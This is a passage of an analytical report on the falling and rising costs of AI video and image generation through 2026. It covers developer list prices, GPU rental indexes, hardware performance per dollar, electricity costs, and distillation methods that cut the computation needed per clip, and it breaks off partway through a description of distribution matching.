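In 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, raised prices in its consumer app, Jimeng, but offered software developers a cheaper model. Jimeng users had queued for eight to ten hours on the first day of general access to the Seedance 2.0 model. One creator calculated that the price of a 15-second video rose from 0.65 yuan (about 9 cents) to as much as 5.03 yuan (70 cents), including a fee for skipping the queue. The developers' model, a smaller version called Seedance 2.0 Mini, was offered in June at about 0.5 yuan (7 cents) a second, half the standard model's price.

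### List prices for video since 2025

The table shows what makers charged developers for one second of 720p video. Every price except Veo 2's includes sound.

| Date | Model | Price per second |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Veo 2 (Google), silent | $0.50 |
| Mid-2025 | Veo 3 / Veo 3 Fast (Google) | $0.75 / $0.40 |
| September 2025 | Veo 3 / Veo 3 Fast, after cuts | $0.40 / $0.15 |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 / Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | $0.10 / $0.30 |
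| Early 2026 | Grok Imagine 1.0 (xAI) | $0.07 |
| March 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | $0.14 |
| Spring 2026 | Veo 3.1 / Fast / Lite (Google) | $0.40 / $0.10 / $0.05 |
| Mid-2026 | Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | $0.23 |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | $0.07 |

Most of these prices come from the makers' own price lists: Google Cloud's, OpenAI's and, for Grok Imagine, xAI's *grok-imagine-video*. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* gives the Veo 3 prices before and after the 2025 cuts. TechNode (2026) took the Seedance 2.0 price from ByteDance's Chinese cloud service, and the reseller CometAPI quotes ByteDance's international price list for Seedance 2.5. Kling, a rival model family from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is missing because Kuaishou had not announced a developer price for its new budget model, Kling 4.0 Flash, when TMTPost wrote about it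 in October.

Google's prices are the fairest to compare over time because they come from one seller and cover the same resolution. Its cheapest video with sound fell from $0.40 to $0.05 a second in about a year and a half, or fourfold a year. Its most expensive video with sound fell from $0.75 to $0.40 a second, or about 1.5-fold a year. The most expensive model therefore cost 1.9 times as much as the cheapest in mid-2025 and eight times as much by spring 2026.

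Google's price for silent video fell 4.8-fold a year, from $0.50 for Veo 2 to $0.03 for Veo 3.1 Lite without sound. That is close to the fivefold rate for language models, but it holds only if viewers would rate Lite at least as highly as Veo 2. Google also lists Veo 2 at $0.35 through its Gemini API, and starting from that price would make the rate 3.9-fold.

That decline was over by spring 2026, and prices have since moved both ways. ByteDance charges about 1.5 times as much per token for Seedance 2.5 as for 2.0, according to APIYI (2026), another reseller. On 1 July, Google Cloud began charging 10 percent more to run certain models, including the image generator Nano Banana 2, in a particular region. But Google's Omni 1.2 Flash costs 30 percent less than the version it replaced, and according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), requests to the old version have gone to the new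 one at the lower price since 3 December.

The lowest advertised prices also kept falling. In October, the Chinese company Shengshu launched Vidu Q4 Preview at prices starting from 0.09 yuan a second, or just over 1 cent, according to TMTPost. That may be an introductory rate for its lowest resolution, so it isn't comparable with the 720p prices. It still counts against 程's claim in July that 0.5 yuan a second was near the lowest price that computing costs would allow.

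### Whether the best output costs the most

Some new models cost much more than the ones they replace. xAI released a preview of Grok Imagine 1.5 on 3 June 2026, according to The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026). Pika, which makes video models and resells other companies' models, charges $0.147 a second for the new version at 720p and $0.074 for the older one, according to its *Grok Imagine Video*. Pika adds about 5 percent to xAI's price for the older version. If its markup on the new version is the same, xAI charges about $0.14 a second for it, twice what xAI charges for the older one.

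The gap is even wider between models on Pika's own app. GenCost's *Pika Pricing (December 2026)* lists a five-second 720p clip at 20 credits with Pika 2.5 and about 122 with Seedance 2.5. Pika may be favouring its own model, but changing chip prices can't explain a sixfold difference within one app on the same day.

Blind comparisons give a different picture. In the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, people choose between two clips without knowing which models made them. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 entered at the top of that ranking, at less than a fifth of Veo 3.1's price. In April 2026 Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 took first place for silent video, with 1,378 points on the Elo scale to Seedance 2.0's 1,273. The formula for turning such a lead into a share of votes is:

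share preferring the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A lead of 105 points means about 65 percent of voters would choose HappyHorse's clip over Seedance's. Yet Alibaba priced HappyHorse's successor, HappyHorse 1.1, at 0.9 yuan ($0.13) a second for 720p and offered 40 percent off. By November an open-weights model was among the top three, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

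A high list price is a poor sign of high quality. Google Cloud still charges $0.50 a second for Veo 2, ten times its price for Veo 3.1 Lite with sound. Companies do sell at widely different prices, as the two-tier view holds, but competition has often kept the most popular model out of the expensive tier. A company can keep charging a premium only if it offers something rivals cannot quickly copy, such as consistent characters across a long scene or close integration with editing software.

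### Longer and sharper clips

The two-tier view is stronger when applied to the price of a whole clip. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced the 30 percent price cut alongside 15-second clips, which are 50 percent longer than before, as Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, points out. Google bills 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video, at $17.50 per million before the change and $12 after it:

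10 seconds × 5,792 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.01

15 seconds × 5,792 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.04

Anyone who always makes the longest clip now pays slightly more, despite the cut. The increase is much larger for Seedance. A 15-second clip from version 2.0 cost about $2 at 720p, while the 30-second clip that version 2.5 can make costs about $7.

Pika's *Seedance 2.5* gives the formula for billing higher resolutions:

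tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

At 24 frames per second, 1080p video uses 48,600 tokens a second, 2.25 times as many as 720p. Pika charged $9.36 per million tokens at 1080p during a promotion that ended on 16 September. Without the 24 percent discount, the rate would be about $12.30, and a 30-second clip would cost about $18. Eight seconds of 720p video from Veo 3.1 Lite costs 40 cents.

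Higher resolution need not use up so much of the savings, however. Google's price for 4K video from Omni is exactly its price for 720p video plus its fee for enlarging 720p to 4K, which comes to three times the 720p price for nine times as many pixels. In dollar terms, sound adds less to the price of cheap models than expensive ones, at 2 cents a second for Veo 3.1 Lite and 20 cents for Veo 3.1.

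Customers' standards are rising as well. TMTPost describes producers of AI dramas moving from low-budget trials to more polished work, which pushes model makers to compete on subtle emotion, storytelling and finish. A studio's spending can therefore grow while the price of 2025-quality footage falls. Someone who wants eight seconds of plausible phone footage doesn't need 4K or a 30-second scene, so they can pay the lower price.

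### Images

Image prices have moved apart for a different reason. The cheap ones barely changed, while the expensive ones rose.

| Date | Model | About 1 megapixel | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DALL·E 3 HD (OpenAI) | $0.08 | not offered |
| 2025 | Imagen 4 Fast / Imagen 4 Ultra (Google) | $0.02 / $0.06 | not listed |
| August 2025 | Nano Banana (Google) | $0.039 | not listed |
| Late 2025 | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | $0.134 | $0.24 |
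| By August 2026 | Nano Banana 2 / 2 Lite (Google) | $0.067 / $0.034 | $0.15 / not listed |
| By November 2026 | Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | $0.034 | $0.113 |

The DALL·E price comes from *2025/2026 Complete OpenAI Model Cost Calculator*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's rates, and the others come from Google's price lists. Google Cloud charges 2 cents an image for Imagen 2, Imagen 3 Fast and Imagen 4 Fast, so its cheapest price has not fallen across three generations, although the pictures have improved. Google's top price for a one-megapixel image rose from 6 cents to 13.4 cents during 2025 and has stayed there. The top price went from 3 times the cheapest price to 6.7 times.

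Part of that increase buys more pixels, since 13.4 cents also covers an image of about four megapixels. In the middle of the range, Nano Banana 2 costs 72 percent more than the first Nano Banana, but Nano Banana 2.1 costs half as much as Nano Banana 2, slightly less than the first version.

The flat price of 2 cents is a poor guide to the cost of computing. Z-Image's fast version needs less than 0.06 cents of processor time per image, so even a model that needed ten times as much would cost less than 0.6 cents per image to run. Companies that run open models themselves can save most of the difference between that cost and the 2-cent price, but customers who buy single images from Google have saved none of it.

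### Why list prices are a poor guide to compute cost

Google Cloud charges three prices for the same one-megapixel image from Nano Banana 2.1: 1.7 cents if the customer can wait for spare capacity, 3.4 cents normally and 6 cents for priority. Generating the image presumably takes much the same work each time, so a large part of the higher prices is for getting chips at a busy moment.

Companies also set prices by looking at other products. When Omni Flash opened to developers, Google's Logan Kilpatrick advertised it at 10 cents a second, "same as Veo 3.1 Fast!", as quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Omni Flash pricing*. Two different models are very unlikely to cost exactly the same to run. The later cut to 7 cents could reflect cheaper computing, a thinner profit margin or both.

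Other prices may be below cost, as Sora's possibly was. xAI calls its price for extending a video a "promotional rate", and Alibaba discounted HappyHorse while trying to win customers from ByteDance. Some users pay nothing per clip. Basic and Premium subscribers to the social network X get Grok Imagine as part of their plan, and Google offers some of Omni 1.2 Flash's features free in its Flow and Vids apps.

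Per-token prices don't show how computing costs grow with clip length. Under Pika's formula, a ten-second Seedance clip costs twice as much as a five-second one, but going from five to ten seconds multiplies the computation for Wan2.1 by about 3.5. Either ByteDance earns less on long clips or it has found a way to avoid that growth.

Resellers' prices add further noise, and a price history that mixed them with makers' prices could show almost any trend. Higgsfield, an online video platform, sold Seedance 2.0 for $0.30 a second, about twice ByteDance's own price, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Coinis' *Sora 2 / Sora 2 Pro* put Sora 2 at $0.17 a second, 70 percent above OpenAI's list price, but Coinis sold Veo 3 for 15 percent less than Google did. In August 2026 APIYI raised its price for five seconds of Seedance 2.5 at 720p from $0.90 to $1.35, moving from below ByteDance's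 own price of $1.16 to above it.

### Rejected clips and human work

Rejected clips multiply the price of usable video just as they multiply its compute cost, a point that *Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026) credits to the software company Activepieces. If people keep between one clip in two and one in eleven, a usable second costs $0.10 to $0.55 with Veo 3.1 Lite and $0.80 to $4.40 with Veo 3.1. Lite is cheaper per usable second unless people keep its clips less than an eighth as often as Veo 3.1's.

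The reseller Atlas Cloud warns that a company expecting a $500 bill for video can receive one for $3,000 because of rewritten prompts, safety filters and users who ask for another version. A sixfold increase is within the range above, but Atlas Cloud gives it as an illustration and sells a competing service. Safety filters should add little to the bill on Google Cloud, which charges only for the input when it blocks the result.

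Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* recommends testing ideas at low resolution, which reduces the waste. At Omni 1.2 Flash's rates, ten attempts at a ten-second clip cost $6.95 at 720p. Ten attempts at 360p cost $2.32, and enlarging the best one to 720p adds 35 cents. The total is 62 percent lower, though the enlarged clip may have less fine detail than one made at 720p.

For a carefully finished piece, people's time can cost far more than computing. Suppose an editor earning $30 an hour spends eight hours on a one-minute video and keeps one clip in four. (The wage, hours and success rate are invented.) The costs would be:

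| Model | Generating 240 seconds | Editor | Total | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $12 | $240 | $252 | 5% |
| Veo 3.1 | $96 | $240 | $336 | 29% |

If Lite became ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall by only 4 percent. The editor's wage also helps explain why some buyers accept high prices, because Veo 3.1 would pay for itself in this example if it saved about three hours of the editor's work. A price cut lowers total costs by a much larger percentage for anyone who produces clips in bulk and publishes them unedited, because generation makes up nearly all of their costs.

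Drama producers fall in between. The head of an AI drama platform owned by the software company Wondershare told 程 that the cost of releasing frequent episodes, not the technology, holds most teams back. The platform was promoting a half-price offer on HappyHorse at the time, so the remark was partly a sales pitch. But even at the reduced price of about 0.71 yuan a second, generating a two-minute episode would cost about $48 if the team used one clip in four, or more than $1,400 a month for a daily series.

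## Whether computing power is still getting cheaper

From 2023 to 2025, buyers of AI chips got more computing per dollar each year. But between January and the end of 2026, the price of renting a given amount of computing on those chips rose by roughly 50%.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The price of a unit of performance therefore fell by about a third a year (1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67), close to the 30 percent that Zheng and colleagues assumed in their forecast of image costs. For each quarter, the researchers added up sales of 24 kinds of chip:

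performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't count as an improvement. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars, and popular chips count for more than rare ones.

Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 generation to its successor, Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79 percent of the spending in Epoch AI's data. The average dollar spent that quarter bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The GB300 offered the same 2.3 times, so buying only GB300s would not have raised the average, and another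 jump needs a new generation of chips or lower prices.

Over a longer period the trend is slower. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33 percent a year. The study counted each processor model once, however popular, and measured 32-bit arithmetic, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Chips that researchers used for machine learning improved somewhat faster, doubling in performance per dollar every 2.07 years.

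The 49 percent figure has several limits as a guide to the cost of video. It covers only the chip or card, not the server, network or building. Most chips are listed at a single price throughout, so later discounts and surcharges are missing. Google's and Amazon's chips are priced at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer. The speeds are peaks from specification sheets, and some are reached only with low-precision numbers. The GB300 is much faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but not at 16-bit, so a video model that runs at 16 bits gains little from the GB300's 32 percent lead in performance per dollar. Above all, the data end in December 2025, just before the market turned.

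### Why slow memory matters less for video than for text

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, keeping the number format fixed. Speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, those rates would make arithmetic about 127 times faster and bandwidth about eight times greater. Launch prices also doubled roughly every five years. Adjusting for that increase suggests that a dollar bought about 41 percent more arithmetic each year but only about 7 percent more bandwidth.

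Slow memory slows language models considerably, because they write one token at a time and may have to read all their weights from memory for each one. A video model reads its weights once per pass and applies them to tens of thousands of pieces of the clip. At 16 bits, the weights of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 occupy 28 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 moves about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read them in about 0.016 seconds, while the whole pass takes 32.6 seconds. The chip also has to move intermediate results to and from memory, but arithmetic takes most of the time, so video has benefited from arithmetic improving faster than memory.

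That advantage may shrink. When software reduces the arithmetic, memory traffic becomes a larger share of the remaining work, and a model that generates video frame by frame, like Yin's CausVid, processes fewer pieces of the video each time it reads its weights. Memory size also matters, because those 28 gigabytes nearly fill the card's 32.

### The rise in rents

GPU rents had mostly fallen for nearly three years. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a one-year H100 contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Based on the middle of each range, the rent fell about 21 percent a year. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data firm Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had doubted anyone would need a price index if computing was only going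 to get cheaper.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) then reported that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The March price was still below the 2023 level and about the same as in mid-2024, but by then renters could barely find any chips. Some customers competed to pay $14 an hour for B200s, which are Blackwell chips, in Amazon's cloud.

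The most visible cause was demand for coding agents, but SemiAnalysis also named image and video generation as a major one, citing ByteDance's Seedance and Google's Nano Banana. The popularity of cheap synthetic media thus helped raise the price of the computing used to make it. Scarce memory made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by much more than the cost of their parts had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations as a result.

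Rents went on rising in the autumn, though by how much depends on the index:

| What the index measures | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, composite of many clouds' prices | $2.84 (October 2025) | $2.80 (March 2026) | −1% |
| B200, composite of many clouds' prices | $5.52 (early September 2026) | $6.62 (early December 2026) | +20% |
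| B200, completed rentals | $6.38 (early September 2026) | $8.92 (early December 2026) | +40% |
| B300, completed rentals | about $14.30 (mid-October 2026) | $10.87 (23 November 2026) | −24% |

The composite figures come from SemiAnalysis, and those for completed rentals come from Ornn, another price-data firm. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave hourly prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, a faster Blackwell chip. Depending on the source and the week, a B200 cost from under $7 to nearly $10 an hour.

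The first two rows show how much two measures of the same chip's rental price can differ. SemiAnalysis's composite barely moved during the worst of the winter shortage, although its own contract survey found a 38 percent rise. Companies that rent out chips on demand tend to leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods, so when demand jumps they run out of chips before they change the price. An index that relies partly on posted prices can then show a price at which hardly anyone can rent a chip.

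Advertised and completed prices also differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. The index covered rentals from smaller specialist clouds and gave large deals more weight. SemiAnalysis gives more weight to the biggest cloud companies and rejects implausible jumps. Neither method is wrong, but a trend that starts with one index and ends with another can be badly off.

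### Did rents fall in late November?

Reports in the last week of November suggested that the shortage was easing. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out chips as well as using them for its own AI, had reportedly cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. These reports trace back to a note SemiAnalysis sent to institutional clients. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reposts an account of the note by the Chinese newswire Cailianshe. According to that account, the cut brought small customers' rents down to about what Anthropic and Google pay for large volumes.

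Musk's reply on X is the closest thing to a first-hand source. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported on 28 November that he said deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, but some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and the average rent SpaceX charges was rising. He thus confirmed that prices were falling for small customers, but not the dollar figures. Because SpaceX rents out GPUs, he also has a reason to play down any fall.

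Data from early December support a modest decline in prices. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次"环比下跌"，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributed the drop to new supply rather than weaker demand. In an article carried by InternetUA as *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), Ornn's head of markets likewise described a one-time dip after new US rules restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* gives a more pessimistic account of demand, describing a sudden excess of supply.

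If Musk's account is right, this split in prices favours video makers. A single chip can generate a clip, and a service with many customers can generate thousands at once on chips that exchange little data. The big connected clusters, whose rents he says are still rising, matter more to companies training large models.

### How chips can improve while computing gets dearer

Epoch AI's figures describe what it costs to buy a chip, whereas most video services rent theirs. For a renter:

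cost of a unit of computing = rent per hour ÷ work done per hour

Better chips raise the bottom of that fraction, but the top depends on what other customers will pay. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, which comes to $0.59 an hour over five years of continuous use. The server, network, building, staff and borrowing raise the owner's full cost well above that. But the purchase price of a chip already in its rack doesn't change, so when its rent goes from $2 to $3 an hour, most of the extra dollar is profit for the owner. Cheaper hardware lowers the minimum rent that owners can afford to charge, and how far rents stay above that minimum depends on how scarce chips are.

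Scarcity also removes much of the advantage of using the newest chip. The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 took 31 minutes to make a five-second clip on an H100 and 8 minutes on a GB300. At EconoTimes' late-November rents, with the B300's rent standing in for the GB300's, the clip would cost:

H100: 31 ÷ 60 × $2.95 = $1.52

GB300: 8 ÷ 60 × $10.85 = $1.45

The newer chip is nearly four times as fast but costs nearly four times as much to rent. Different teams timed the two chips, so the 7-cent difference is weak evidence that either one is cheaper to use.

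The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, yet it rented for 2.3 times as much, at $6.88 an hour. It has more and faster memory, and language-model companies may be paying for that, but anyone whose video model fits on an H100 has little reason to.

The table below estimates the net change over 2026 by converting rents into the price of the 16-bit computing that an H100 can do in an hour. It assumes a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The January rents, just under $2 for an H100 and just under $5 for a B200, come from Digital Citizen's *nvidia a100 h100 and b200 rental prices rise*.

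| Chip and closing index | January 2026 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.00 | $2.95 | +48% |
| B200, composite of many clouds' prices | $2.17 | $2.88 | +32% |
| B200, completed rentals | $2.17 | $3.88 | +78% |

At the end of the year, renting the cheapest option in the table cost 44 percent more than renting an H100 in January for the same amount of computing. A fair central estimate is that prices rose by about 50 percent, so a dollar bought about a third less computing. Part of the rise could be an artefact, because the opening and closing figures come from different indexes. But SemiAnalysis's contract series and Ornn's B200 series each rose by nearly 40 percent within five months, so prices clearly rose.

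At the rates of hardware improvement Epoch AI measured, a 48 percent price rise cancels 12 to 17 months of progress. Anyone already using the fastest video software now needs a further 1.5-fold gain in efficiency to bring the cost of a clip back to its January level.

Prices for language models show that AI output can get cheaper while chips get more expensive. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes token prices plunging during 2026 as GPU rents climbed. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that B200 rents rose 48 percent between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. A company paying those rents would have needed to use about 2.9 times less chip time per token (1.48 ÷ 0.51) to keep its margin, which would be a large improvement for software alone to deliver in three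 months. Phillips attributes the falling token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so sellers probably absorbed some of the difference.

### Graphics cards at home

Home users face rising prices too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards cost 35 percent more in October than three months earlier. The site uses the lowest in-stock price for each model in ten countries, so fancier versions cost even more. In the United States, the cheapest RTX 5050, an entry-level card, went from $310 to $420 in one month.

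Memory is a likely cause. Graphics cards and AI servers use different kinds of memory, but the same few companies make both and can shift factory capacity between them. TechSpot also cites reports that supply of the RTX 5090, the most capable consumer card, is severely constrained.

A rough calculation shows how much the card's price matters. Suppose an RTX 5090 costs $5,000, two and a half times its launch price, and its owner uses it eight hours a day for three years. The card then costs $0.57 an hour. If the computer draws 0.8 kilowatts and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 14 cents. The 54-minute clip from the unmodified Wan2.1 would cost:

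0.9 hours × ($0.57 + $0.14) = $0.64

At the card's launch price of about $2,000, a clip would cost 33 cents. A card price 2.5 times as high roughly doubles that. Even at the higher price, a clip costs less than half as much as on a rented H100 if the owner keeps the card busy. If the card were used only one hour a day, the clip would cost more than $4, and renting would be much cheaper.

Someone who already owns the card pays only about 13 cents in electricity to generate the clip. High card prices therefore limit how many new people can generate video at home, but they do little to stop existing owners.

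### How much of the cost is electricity

Electricity is a small part of what a renter pays. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the data centre. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 21 cents an hour, about 2 percent of the B300's $10.85 hourly rent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If we double that for the rest of the server and the cooling, its electricity costs 14 cents an hour, about 5 percent of its rent.

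By this estimate, an eight-minute clip on a GB300 would use about 0.28 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost 2.8 cents. This energy use is close to Chung and colleagues' highest figure for one video, which works out to 0.32 kilowatt-hours. If electricity prices doubled, the cost of generating video on rented chips would rise by only 2 to 5 percent.

Power affects rents more through supply, since a chip is useless without a connected, powered building. Phillips expects AI to become more expensive to provide because of higher borrowing costs and because regulators are increasingly resisting data-centre construction.

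### When the shortage might end

The clearest reason to expect lower rents is that chip production is growing quickly. In June 2026, the bank JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. That would be a 43 percent increase in 2027, and the new chips should also be faster. SpaceX alone plans to install a large number of Nvidia's next generation of chips in 2027. If buyers switch to that generation as they did to Blackwell, Epoch AI's measure could jump again in 2027 or 2028.

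Some of the new capacity will go to smaller renters, who had trouble finding chips in 2026. 凤凰网 lists more than 600 megawatts from an Nvidia programme with several cloud companies, 3 gigawatts at SpaceX and about 300 megawatts that the new US export rules have freed from overseas customers. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, that is enough power for roughly 1.9 million GB300s. Not all of it will reach the rental market. Musk is himself looking to rent GB300s so that one of SpaceX's data centres can concentrate on training.

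Prices for future delivery have also changed direction. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later, which makes sense only if they feared that rents would rise or chips would run out. By late November, SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the going rate, according to SpaceX资讯. Buyers could also reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for February, whereas in March everything due before August or September was already taken.

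Much depends on whether Anthropic keeps renting computing power from SpaceX, since its payments made up almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是"伪超大规模厂商"* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive told analysts the lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk says Anthropic told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more computing power. If Anthropic leaves and builds elsewhere, other customers could get those chips, but Anthropic's total demand for computing would not have fallen.

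Shortages of memory and factory capacity could delay any fall in prices. In the spring, SemiAnalysis pointed to tight supplies of several kinds of memory and of TSMC's 3-nanometre production, which makes many of the most advanced chips. At the time, the firm thought rents were more likely to rise than fall. It also noted that cloud companies that expect higher prices buy hardware early, which makes the shortage worse. Buying early can also leave companies with more servers than they need, which they may then rent out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported brokers' accounts of start-ups that seemed to have committed to too many servers.

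Long contracts will slow price changes in both directions. For most of 2026, the biggest AI companies and cloud providers reserved nearly all new chips, for up to five years. Those chips may not return to the open market until about 2031, when they could become a large supply of cheap, ageing hardware still good enough for short clips. But their owners may not have to accept low prices. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for running open models can keep older Nvidia chips valuable after newer ones arrive.

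More competition for Nvidia could lower prices even without a glut. By Epoch AI's figures, Google gets about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar from its TPU v6e chip as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which Google avoids by designing its own chips. Google has begun selling its chips to others, and the investment bank Evercore ISI expects those sales to reach $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, according to EconoTimes. Outside buyers will pay a markup too, so they won't get the whole saving.

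### How much further chips can improve

The supply forecasts don't depend on a breakthrough before 2031, but some of the ways chips got faster are running out. One is making chips larger. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's chips grew until they approached the largest area that the manufacturing equipment can print at once. Nvidia then joined two pieces of silicon in Blackwell. Adding silicon raises speed, but it also raises the cost of each processor, so it improves performance per dollar less than fitting more circuits into the same area does.

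Moving data is another obstacle. TechTarget's *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot February 2026* (2026) reports that a rack-sized AI system spends 70 percent or more of its power on transferring data. If that is right, even eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would cut the system's electricity use by at most 30 percent.

Much of the speed that Nvidia advertises comes from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a rule of thumb for rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, because it compares older chips doing 16-bit arithmetic with newer ones doing 4-bit. They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they consider it implausible that the numbers can keep getting shorter. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved their length twice. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, so a video model would have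 to produce realistic pictures using numbers with only two possible values.

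## How models came to need less computing per clip

While chip rents rose by about half during 2026, researchers cut the chip time needed for a clip by a factor of 100 or more. The clearest example is JetDiffusion, a faster version of Wan2.1 that Wu and colleagues published in November. On a GB300, the unmodified 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 takes 489 seconds to make a 4.8-second clip of 720p video (77 frames), while JetDiffusion takes 4.1 seconds. On an RTX 5090, the time falls from an estimated 3,177 seconds to 11.6.

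JetDiffusion combines several methods, and Wu and colleagues worked out what each one adds on the RTX 5090:

| Change, added to those above it | Time for the clip | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model: 50 steps, two passes each | 3,177 s | |
| One pass per step | 1,591 s | 2.0× |
| 3 steps | 100 s | 15.9× |
| Sparse attention with 4-bit numbers | 34.7 s | 2.9× |
| 4-bit numbers in the other large layers | 15.6 s | 2.2× |
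| Lighter decoder | 11.6 s | 1.3× |

The researchers measured only the last two times directly. They estimated the others from versions of the model with fewer layers, because the unmodified model doesn't fit in the card's 32 GB of memory.

Most of the gain comes from running the network 3 times instead of 100, a factor of 33. Each pass is also about 9 times faster on the RTX 5090 and 3.8 times faster on the GB300. Together, these changes make the network's share of the work roughly 300 times faster on the RTX 5090 and 127 times faster on the GB300. The whole job sped up somewhat less, by factors of 273 and 119, because processing the prompt and decoding the video improved less.

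### Fewer passes

Step distillation trains a copy of the model, called the student, to do in a few steps what the original, called the teacher, does in dozens. The teacher would produce only a blurry average of many possible clips if it took three long steps, so the student has to learn to produce a single clip.

Progressive distillation, an early method, trains a student model to do in one step what a teacher model does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for another round, so each round halves the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues describe this and several later methods in their survey of sparse attention.

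Consistency training teaches the student to predict the finished clip directly. The teacher moves from noise to a clip in small steps, and the student should predict the same clip from every point on that path. During training, the program takes a noisy clip, uses the teacher to move it a short way along the path, and has the student predict the finished clip from both points. It then adjusts the student to bring the two predictions together. Prediction is easy near the end of the path, where little noise is left. Repeated training makes predictions from noisier points match these, until the student can cover most of the path in one jump. The *FastHunyuan Model Card* describes an earlier video model made this way, which needs 6 steps instead of 50 and runs about eight times faster. Its training took 320 rounds on 32 GPUs.

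Distribution matching, which JetDiffusion uses for its final stage of training, doesn't require the student to follow the teacher's path. It requires only that the student's clips, taken together, resemble the teacher's:

1. The student makes a clip in a few steps.
2. The program adds noise to that clip.
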